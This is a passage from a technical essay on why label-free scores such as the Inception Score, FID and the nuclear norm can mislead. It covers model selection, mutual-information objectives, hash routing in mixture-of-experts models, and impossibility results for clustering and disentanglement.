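The adjusted noise scored about 15 times as high as real photographs. The best published generators of the time scored around 10.

The ranges for real photographs come from three implementations of the classifier with similar accuracy on ImageNet. On the same CIFAR10 images, one gave a score 11.5% higher than another did. Barratt and Sharma point out that such differences could explain the gap between a record-breaking generator and other generators. They also object to using the score for datasets other than ImageNet. On CIFAR10, the classifier's most common labels included "milk can" and "fox squirrel", neither of which is a CIFAR10 class.

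The score has nevertheless remained in use. *Ten Years of Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (2023) describes it as widely used, and *A Multi-Armed Bandit Approach to Online Selection and Evaluation of Generative Models* (2024) calls it a "standard metric". According to the 2023 survey, near-identical images can inflate it. A generator that repeats one picture per class can get a high score this way, but one that always produces the same picture gets the lowest score, 1.

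### Comparing generated images with real ones

An obvious repair is to bring in the real data. The Mode Score does this through the label proportions t of the training images:

log(Mode Score) = average D(output, t) − D(average output, t)

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. However, *Activation Maximization Generative Adversarial Nets* (2017) shows that the two scores are equivalent. If one expands both divergences, the terms containing t cancel, and what remains is S.

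The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel and colleagues proposed in 2017, makes a real comparison. It takes the features that the classifier computes just before its final layer, for both generated and real images, and compares their averages and their spread. For a single feature, it is

FID = (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)²

where m₁ and s₁ are the mean and standard deviation for the real images, m₂ and s₂ are those for the generated ones, and 0 is the best result. With many features, it also compares how they vary together. Pictures that push the classifier to near certainty now tend to lose points, because most real photographs don't do that.

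FID still compares only summaries of two collections. The six snout lengths from the clustering example (1, 2, 3, 7, 8 and 9) have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of about 3.1. A generator that alternates between two pictures, with snouts of about 1.9 and 8.1, matches both and gets an FID of 0. Such a match is much harder to achieve with thousands of features, but copying the real photographs still gives a perfect result. Barratt and Sharma note that a model can score well on most measures of this kind by memorising its training data.

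### Predicting accuracy without labels

A classifier's inputs have correct labels, but often nobody has collected them for the data it is now classifying. In *Confidence and Dispersity Speak*, Deng, Suh and colleagues (2023) predict accuracy on such data from the *prediction matrix* P, a table with one row of probabilities for each of the N inputs and one column for each of the K labels. Their measure is the table's *nuclear norm* (the sum of its singular values) divided by the largest value that norm can take.

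The calculation is simple when every prediction is certain. If n₁ inputs get the first label, n₂ the second, and so on, the singular values are the square roots of these counts:

nuclear norm = (√n₁ + √n₂ + … + √n_K) / √(KN)

This assumes at least as many inputs as labels. The value is 1 when the labels are equally common and smaller when they are not. Uncertain predictions also lower it, as in the example of six photographs, three of cats and three of dogs.

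| How the model labels the photographs | Nuclear norm | S |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) for every photograph | 0.50 | 0 |
| "Cat", with certainty, for every photograph | 0.71 | 0 |
| Correct label, 90% sure each time | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Correct label, with certainty | 1 | 1 |
| Label by odd or even file number, with certainty | 1 | 1 |

The nuclear norm therefore rewards confidence and balance, as S does, and reordering the rows of P leaves it unchanged. Yet both measures track true accuracy closely. Deng and colleagues tested each of twelve trained classifiers on 95 altered versions of its test set, made by applying 19 kinds of corruption at five strengths. The table gives the average rank correlation between each measure and true accuracy, where 1 means that the measure ranks the 95 versions in exactly the same order as true accuracy does. CUB-200 is a collection of photographs of 200 kinds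 of bird.

| Measure | ImageNet | CIFAR10 | CUB-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence term alone | 0.968 | 0.988 | 0.885 |
| S | 0.982 | 0.994 | 0.995 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.989 | 0.995 | 0.997 |

This success may be partly due to the design of the test. Stronger corruption usually lowers accuracy, so any measure that falls steadily as the images get worse will do well. But the nuclear norm also gave reasonable estimates for sketches, paintings and newly collected photographs. It was unreliable when class sizes were very unequal, for example when the rarest class had a tenth as many images as the most common one. Measures based on confidence alone were more stable in those cases.

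In *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to twelve measures and a second task, ranking different models on the same unlabelled data. Measures that combined confidence with balance generally did best in both tasks, and the nuclear norm was the most reliable overall. Severe class imbalance remained a problem. Shuffling the predictions among the test inputs would not change any of the twelve measures.

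### Two accuracies for the same predictions

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that no method can estimate an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on new data unless further assumptions leave only one possible relation between the new inputs and their labels. This holds even if we know the old data and their labels perfectly, and know exactly how common every input is in the new data. If two different labelings of the new data both fit everything we know, a classifier that agrees with the first is perfect if the first is correct, but makes errors if the second is correct.

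The ambiguity arises even under ordinary assumptions. Suppose half of a clinic's patients are ill, and a scan shows a spot in 90% of the ill patients and 30% of the healthy ones. A classifier that calls everyone with a spot "ill" is right 80% of the time. Later, the share of scans with a spot rises from 60% to 78%, which has two standard explanations.

| What changed | Share of patients who are ill | Accuracy |
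|---|---|---|
| The illness is more common but looks the same on a scan | 80% | 86% |
| Spots are more common but carry the same risk of illness | 61% | 78% |

The scans and the predictions are identical in both cases, but the classifier has improved in one and worsened in the other. Garg and colleagues use a similar example, with bell curves, to show that a method correct under one explanation must be wrong under the other.

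They nevertheless propose a method, *average thresholded confidence*. It uses labelled old data to choose a confidence threshold so that the share of predictions above it equals the classifier's accuracy on that data. The share of new predictions above the same threshold is the estimate of accuracy on the new data. For corrupted or newly collected versions of CIFAR10 and ImageNet, the best version of the method was off by less than 5 percentage points on average. Its errors were larger, between 6.6 and 18.3 points, when the new images showed kinds of object missing from the training data, such as unfamiliar breeds within a familiar class, and the competing methods did even worse.

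The nuclear norm is also harder to interpret, because converting a value such as 0.7 into an accuracy requires fitting a line that relates the two, using several labeled test sets. Garg and colleagues tried this with another confidence-based measure and found that a line fitted to familiar kinds of object fitted poorly on new kinds.

### Choosing among a million models

Selecting a model is a harder test than ordering datasets, because only the model with the highest score matters. In *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2022) tested selection rules on 1,000,000 saved models. The models came from ten methods that adapt a classifier to new images by training it on labelled old images and unlabelled new ones.

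The table shows how well four rules ranked the models on 18 tasks with pictures of everyday objects. The figures are rank correlations with true accuracy on the new data, weighted toward models with a high score or a high accuracy. A perfect ranking gets 100. ATDOC trains on labels the model itself predicts, BNM trains the model to raise the nuclear norm, and BSP adds a penalty on the features.

| Selection rule | All ten methods | ATDOC | BNM | BSP |
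|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear norm on new data | 57.0 | 92.4 | 43.2 | 38.1 |
| Confidence term on new data | 44.4 | 68.4 | 39.6 | not compared here |
| ClassAMI on old and new data | 75.9 | 78.2 | 76.1 | 59.0 |
| Accuracy on held-out old data | 86.7 | 89.5 | 87.2 | 86.6 |

The nuclear norm was excellent for judging models trained with ATDOC and much worse for models trained to raise it. Training on the score may explain part of the drop, but not all of it, because the rule did even worse with BSP, which doesn't train on the score. The nuclear norm was also the best rule on two other datasets, where accuracy on old data was a poor guide.

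ClassAMI clusters the inputs by their features and measures how closely the clusters agree with the predicted labels, correcting for chance agreement.

Even with the best rule for each training method, the selected models were on average 1.7 to 6.3 points less accurate than the best ones available. In some tasks, the original classifier was more accurate than the selected models. The worst cases came from adapting a digit classifier to a harder version of MNIST. Among models trained on S, those selected with ClassAMI averaged 22.0% accuracy, compared with 63.2% for the best models and 57.6% for the original classifier.

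### Why a strong correlation can fail

These results are compatible because they concern different sets of models. Deng and colleagues took classifiers trained on correct labels and changed only the test images. When such a classifier fails, it often becomes unsure or assigns too many images to a few classes, and either one lowers the nuclear norm. A hash labelling of ImageNet would have a nuclear norm near 1 and an accuracy of about 0.1%, but training on correct labels and then blurring the test images doesn't produce such a labelling.

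Picking the highest-scoring model favors models whose scores are misleadingly high. Musgrave and colleagues imagine a rule that ranks every model correctly except for a useless one, which it puts first. With 1,000 models, this rule would have an ordinary rank correlation of 0.994, higher than the nuclear norm achieved on ImageNet, and would still select the useless model. The more models someone tries, the more likely it is that one will score well for the wrong reason.

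Training on the score, as Tent and SHOT do, optimises it even more strongly, and a high value afterwards may show only that the training worked. The Inception Score has the same problem. Barratt and Sharma accept that it agrees with human judgement over much of its normal range, but noise optimised for the score nearly reached the maximum. They warn that using the score to choose settings or decide when to stop training indirectly optimises it, although they expect a significant effect only if the field does this for a long time.

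### How many labels a choice needs

A few labels can remove much of this risk, and how many are needed depends on the question. Finding the more accurate of two classifiers requires labels only for the inputs on which they disagree.

*How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (Kuboyama, 2026) considers classifiers that answer the cases they are most confident about and may leave the rest to a person. Suppose models A and B both answer "no" to two questions, but A is more confident about the first and B about the second. If only the second answer is right, B is better because it would have answered that question first, and if only the first is right, A is better for the same reason. Since both models give the same answers, we need the labels to tell which is better.

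In 108 comparisons on nine datasets, labels for the examples on which the models disagreed were always enough to choose the more accurate model, but never enough to choose the better one at this kind of selective answering. Even someone who already knew which labels would be most useful needed 56% to 57% of the labels on average to determine the winner of a selective comparison.

These figures apply to a guarantee that holds whatever the remaining labels turn out to be. An estimate needs far fewer labels. A random sample of 1,000 gives a classifier's accuracy to within about 3 percentage points, 95% of the time, without any assumption about how the data changed.

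### Shuffling the predictions

Anyone who has a model's predictions can check whether a score depends on the inputs at all:

1. Compute the score on the whole dataset.
2. Shuffle the predictions at random among the inputs, leaving the inputs and any true labels or features in place.
3. Compute the score again without rerunning the model.

If a score doesn't change when the predictions are randomly shuffled among the inputs, it doesn't measure which prediction belongs to which input. For a perfect classifier of the six photographs, shuffling lowers accuracy from 100% to 50% on average, while S and the nuclear norm both stay at 1.

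Computing the score on the whole dataset at once is important. Researchers usually compute the Inception Score on ten batches and average the results, so shuffling images between batches can change it slightly, even though the formula ignores which image produced which prediction.

The check also works for text-to-image generators. Shuffling the images among the descriptions doesn't change the Inception Score or FID of the full collection, so neither score can detect that an image of a dog was generated from a description of a cat.

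A score that does fall after shuffling may still be a poor guide to accuracy. ClassAMI depends on the pairing, and its average correlation with accuracy was 75.9 when Musgrave and colleagues computed it on old and new data together. On the new data alone, the correlation was −21.3, so less accurate models tended to score higher.

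## What a term must do to tie the score to the input

Like ClassAMI, a term added to a training objective can depend on which output belongs to which input and still favour poor models. Suppose the full objective is

F = S + λT

where S is the balance-plus-confidence score, T is the added term and λ is its weight. If a model g has the same outputs as the correct classifier f but pairs them with different inputs, S is equal for the two models, so

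F(g) − F(f) = λ(T(g) − T(f))

If re-pairing inputs with outputs never changes the term T, every scrambled version of the correct labelling gets the same score as the correct one. A term that ties the score to the input must therefore change under re-pairing. A restriction on the model class fits the same formula if we set T to minus infinity for every labelling the model cannot produce.

This condition is necessary but not sufficient. For the six photographs of cats and dogs, T could count how many labels match the odd/even rule. Many re-pairings change that count, but T rewards a meaningless labelling. The correct grouping wins only if T is higher for it than for any other grouping that scores equally well on S.

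If the classes differ in size, T must also make up for the correct labelling's lower score on S. With five cats and one dog, the odd/even labelling scores 0.35 bits higher on S, so λT must be higher for the correct labelling by more than that. This requires a large enough λ as well as a good T.

### What each link assumes

The table compares the links from the earlier sections, with an example of each in brackets.

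| Link | What it assumes | Wrong labelling that can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on complicated boundaries (RIM) | A smooth boundary or wide gap separates the classes, given the chosen features | An equally smooth split by something else, such as brightness |
| Distances between inputs (GEMINI) | Members of a class are close under the chosen distance | A split by whatever dominates the distance, such as the background |
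| Same label for altered copies (IMSAT) | The alterations preserve the class, and shared copies connect its members | Any balanced assignment of labels to whole groups that share no copies |
| Trained starting model (SHOT) | Its predictions are mostly right, and its errors don't all favour one label | The starting model's systematic errors, such as tumours labelled "normal" |
| One rule applied to rich outputs (a cipher's letter table) | The true rule has the assumed form, and the outputs have distinctive patterns | Another rule of the same form that preserves those patterns |

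Many of the surviving errors are harder to notice than a hash labelling. Anyone who looks through the groups in a hash labelling will soon see that their members have nothing in common. But a split by background produces groups that look coherent, and someone who doesn't know which classes to expect might accept them.

Combining links helps if they allow different errors. If files 1 and 2 share an altered copy, and so do files 4 and 5, the same-label requirement allows only one wrong grouping, which swaps files 3 and 6. With the snout lengths from the clustering example (1, 2, 3, 7, 8 and 9), the distance-based score is 3 for the correct grouping and 1 for the wrong one, so using both links leaves only the correct grouping. If the measurement had been background brightness, the distance-based score might have favored the wrong grouping.

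An older approach ties the score to the input by modelling the inputs themselves. In their tutorial, Ohl and colleagues compare this *generative* clustering to making a template of what clusters look like and stretching it to fit the data. A common template is a bell curve for each cluster. If we fit two bell curves of equal width to the snout lengths, the squared distances from the group means add up to 4 for the correct labelling and 52 for the odd/even one. The correct labelling then makes the six measurements (52/4)³ = 2,197 times as probable as the odd/even one does. This approach too works only if the measurement separates the classes and the template roughly fits them.

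### Mutual information with a representation

An encoder is a network that turns an input into a *representation*, a list of numbers for a later classifier to use. Training an encoder to maximise the mutual information between the input and its representation doesn't determine which representation each input gets, even though the input appears in the formula. Any *invertible* encoder, one whose output is enough to reconstruct the input exactly, preserves all the information. If every input has its own representation, exchanging representations among the inputs doesn't change the mutual information, because each input still has its own.

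In *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019) tested how much this matters. They cut MNIST digits into top and bottom halves, gave each half its own encoder, and trained the encoders to maximise an estimate of the mutual information between the two representations. They then measured how well a linear classifier could recognise the digit from the top half's representation. A linear classifier using raw pixels is right about 85% of the time.

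In one experiment, both encoders were invertible by design, so the true mutual information was at its maximum whatever their weights. The linear classifier's accuracy still rose above 85% during training. The researchers then trained an encoder of the same design to make the classifier's task as hard as possible, and accuracy fell well below that of raw pixels, although the mutual information was the same. They compare this to saving an image as a PNG file, which loses nothing but probably makes the digit harder for a linear classifier to recognise.

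Accuracy rose in the first experiment because the estimate differs from the true mutual information. One of their two estimators, InfoNCE, takes a batch of B digits and computes

average of ln [ e^f(xᵢ, yᵢ) / ((e^f(xᵢ, y₁) + … + e^f(xᵢ, y_B)) / B) ]

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the representations of the two halves of digit i, and f is a *critic*, a function that scores how well two representations fit together. The estimate is high when matching halves get higher scores than mismatched ones. A simple critic can score them this way only if the representations of matching halves are related in a simple way, and arbitrarily scrambling one encoder's representations would usually destroy that relationship. The estimate can therefore act as a linking term even though the true mutual information does not.

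If this explanation is right, a more flexible critic should weaken the link, because it can undo more kinds of scrambling. The results from Tschannen and colleagues fit this prediction. When they used a small neural network as the critic, their other estimator came closer to the true mutual information, but accuracy was barely better than with raw pixels. The simpler critics gave clearly better accuracy.

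The encoder's design also mattered. A network designed for images gave better representations than a plain network trained to the same estimated mutual information, although both reached about 94% when trained on the correct labels. Tschannen and colleagues conclude that the success of such methods may be only loosely connected to mutual information. Ohl and colleagues say their argument about badly placed cluster boundaries extends this result to discrete labels.

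These experiments used half-digits and judged usefulness with a linear classifier. In principle, a flexible enough classifier with enough labelled examples could undo an invertible scrambling and so do equally well with any of the invertible encoders. But a good representation is meant to let a simple classifier do well with only a few labels.

### Agreement between two models

Suppose two networks train together, and the objective rewards them for giving each photograph the same label. This reward does not tie the score to the input. Although shuffling one network's labels lowers their agreement, shuffling both sets of labels in the same way leaves it unchanged. Two networks that both use the odd/even rule, for example, agree on every photograph.

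A test of whether a term ties the score to the input must re-pair inputs and outputs across all the parts that training can change together. Cycle consistency fails this test because its two networks train together, so both can adapt to the new pairing and still agree. If one network stays fixed, agreement with it does tie the score to the input, but the other network also learns the fixed network's mistakes.

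Agreement between separately trained networks is better evidence. The adjusted Rand index between two unrelated hash labellings is about 0, so a value near 1 would be extremely unlikely if each network had learned its own arbitrary labelling. The networks could still share a wrong labelling, for example if both sort photographs by background or read the same identifier from the files.

### What a few true labels add

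Suppose we know the correct labels of M inputs out of N, and the only other guide is S. There are K classes of equal size, and m of the known inputs belong to class k. Since each label must cover N/K inputs, label k has N/K − m places left among the N − M unlabelled inputs. S treats all of these inputs alike, so each of them gets label k in the same share of the labellings that still reach the maximum:

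(N/K − m) / (N − M)

With 1,000 photographs, ten equally sized classes and one known example from each class, about 8 × 10^977 labellings remain. Any other photograph gets its correct label in 99/990 of them, or one tenth, which is no better than guessing. If all ten known examples are cats, the share that labels another photograph "cat" falls to 90/990, or 9.1%, because the examples have used up ten of the 100 cat labels. This is true even of a photograph that looks just like the examples.

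In the worst case, determining every label this way takes N − 1 known labels, because swapping the labels of two unlabelled inputs from different classes doesn't change the score.

However, another link may already force the inputs in each group to share a label. In that case, if no group mixes classes, one known example determines the label of its whole group, so G groups need at most G known labels. For 1,000 inputs in 50 groups of 20, 50 labels are enough, one per group, and if the groups coincide with the ten classes, ten are enough.

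This assumes that someone can see the groups and pick one input from each. Choosing inputs at random requires more labels, because many of the inputs chosen will be from groups that already have one. On average, someone would have to label about 200 of the 1,000 inputs to reach all 50 groups, or about 29 to reach all ten classes.

Groups that mix classes spread errors. If a large group is 90% cats, a single random label will be "cat" nine times out of ten, which makes 90% of the group's labels right. Otherwise it will be wrong for nearly everything. The expected accuracy is

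0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

Taking the majority of three random labels raises this to about 88%, and no number of labels can raise it above 90% unless someone splits the group.

Labels and links can also be combined, as when four labelled images were enough to read the handwritten digits that stood in for the letters of *The Origin of Species*. Four images can show at most four of the ten digits, so much of the information needed to identify the rest must have come from patterns in the text.

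### Where an arbitrary assignment is useful

Some language models use a hash on purpose. In a *mixture of experts*, one layer contains many sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only one or a few of them. This adds parameters without adding much computation per token. Choosing which experts process a token is called *routing*, and the model usually learns how to do it.

Learned routing may also collapse to a nearly constant solution, in which the model sends almost everything to a few experts. Designers therefore often add a term that rewards equal use of the experts. *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models* (Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2021) removed both the learned routing and the extra term. It used a table, fixed before training, that assigns each token in the vocabulary to an expert, so a given token always goes to the same expert.

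They compared this with Switch, a well-known learned method, on Reddit discussions. They measured *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Every model in the table except the ordinary one has one layer with 64 experts.

| How the model chooses the expert | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| No experts (ordinary model) | 24.90 |
| Learned, without a balance term | 24.80 |
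| Learned, with a balance term | 23.65 |
| Random but fixed expert for each token | 23.22 |
| Fixed expert for each token, use roughly equal | 23.16 |
| Similar tokens to the same expert | 23.90 |
| Similar tokens to different experts | 23.17 |
| By position in the text | 25.07 |

The arbitrary assignments beat both learned routing and grouping similar tokens together. Roller and colleagues suggest that similar tokens need finer distinctions, and that separate experts can make these more easily. With 128 experts, the gap between the hash and learned routing grew slightly, with the hash at 22.89 and learned routing at 23.52.

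An arbitrary assignment can work here because it only chooses which expert handles a token. A second loss compares the model's prediction with the actual next token, and each expert learns to do well on the tokens it receives. The experts also receive information about the surrounding text, so the same word can lead to different predictions in different contexts. Before training, it makes little difference which tokens share an expert, as long as the assignment stays fixed. Swapping assignments after training would send tokens to experts trained on other tokens. Assigning tokens by position does badly because position reveals little about the text.

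In another test, the researchers chose the expert by hashing the next token, which the model was supposed to predict. Perplexity dropped to 1.97. With 8,008 possible tokens and 64 experts, the choice of expert reduces the candidates to about 125 on average, and context accounts for most of the remaining narrowing. An arbitrary label can therefore be very informative when another part of the system learns to use it.

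Learned routing still won some comparisons. With five expert layers of 16 experts each, Switch scored 23.00 at its best setting and the hash scored 23.21. On Wikipedia articles with a vocabulary of 267,739 tokens, Switch scored 31.76 and the hash 32.32, although the hash was slightly ahead with a vocabulary of 8,008. In models with 4.5 billion parameters, the hash outperformed another learned method, BASE, throughout training and ran about 11% more updates per second. Given their results, Roller and colleagues suggest that perhaps no existing method routes particularly well, and they recommend further work on learned routing.

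*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes models that use hash routing in the first few layers and learned routing with load balancing elsewhere. According to technical notes titled *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, the larger model uses hash routing in its first three expert layers. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes all expert layers as the company's standard expert design, which suggests that the newer model no longer uses hash routing.

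### Can a better clustering rule avoid assumptions?

A clustering rule that receives the distances between inputs already has a link, but it may still be unable to meet every reasonable demand. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, considers rules that take a set of points with their distances and return groups. He asks for three properties:

- *Scale invariance*: multiplying all distances by the same positive number leaves the groups unchanged.
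- *Richness*: every possible grouping is the result for some set of distances.
- *Consistency*: shrinking distances within groups and stretching distances between them leaves the groups unchanged.

No rule for two or more points has all three properties. The proof supposes that one does. By richness, some set of distances A puts every point in its own group, and another set B puts all the points in one group. Multiplying all the distances in B by a large enough number makes each at least as big as the corresponding distance in A. By scale invariance, the enlarged B still gives one group. But stretching the distances in A, all of which lie between groups, also produces the enlarged B, so by consistency the enlarged B must put every point in its own group, which is a contradiction.

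Most methods in the earlier sections fix the number of groups in advance, which violates richness, so the theorem's proof doesn't apply to them. The theorem also doesn't imply that clustering fails on any particular dataset, or that all groupings are equally good.

Consistency is also open to question. Suppose a rule puts six points in one group, and we then shrink the distances among the first three and among the last three by a factor of a thousand. The points now look like two tight groups, but a consistent rule must still put them in one. The blog post *a negative impossibility theorem* (2013) calls consistency seemingly unassailable, then describes a reply that avoids the theorem by changing the requirements. Other researchers have modified the properties so that single linkage, which repeatedly merges the closest groups, satisfies them, as does k-means if the data contain clear enough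 clusters.

In their tutorial, Ohl and colleagues cite the theorem to argue that no clustering algorithm is absolutely best and that the choice must depend on the intended use. The theorem gives this limited support, since it shows that every rule lacks at least one of the three properties but doesn't determine which one to give up.

### Recovering the factors behind the data

In a *disentangled* representation, each number corresponds to one underlying factor, such as an object's size or brightness. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can find such a representation for arbitrary data from observations alone, however many it has.

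Suppose size a and brightness b vary independently and follow the same bell curve centred at 0. Now define

u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2

The new factors u and v are also independent and follow the same bell curve, but each mixes size with brightness. A generator can recover a and b from u and v and then draw the same pictures, so it is impossible to tell from the pictures which pair is the original. As in re-pairing, the distribution stays the same while the meaning of each value changes. Locatello and colleagues show that infinitely many such mixtures exist for any two or more independent factors with a probability density, whether or not they follow bell curves.

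They also trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets, using six methods, six regularisation strengths and 50 random seeds. The seed and the regularisation strength seemed to matter more than the method, and the researchers found no reliable way to pick the good models without labels. Settings that worked well on one dataset did not solve the problem on another.

Most of the methods achieved what their training terms rewarded. The numbers the encoder sampled for each picture generally became less correlated as regularisation increased. But researchers normally use the averages of those samples as the representation, and for most methods the averages became more correlated.

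The theorem covers arbitrary data, but real data may have helpful structure, as Locatello and colleagues acknowledge. In a follow-up, *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), they add that some models may naturally learn the right factors. The theorem therefore rules out a universal guarantee, but not success on particular data with suitable assumptions or some form of supervision.

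Comon (1994), which Locatello and colleagues cite, shows that if the factors are independent, don't follow bell curves and combine linearly, one can recover them from the observations alone, up to their order and scale. As with the letter table for a cipher, a restricted rule and distinctive patterns together determine the answer. Factors that can combine nonlinearly generally have no comparable guarantee.
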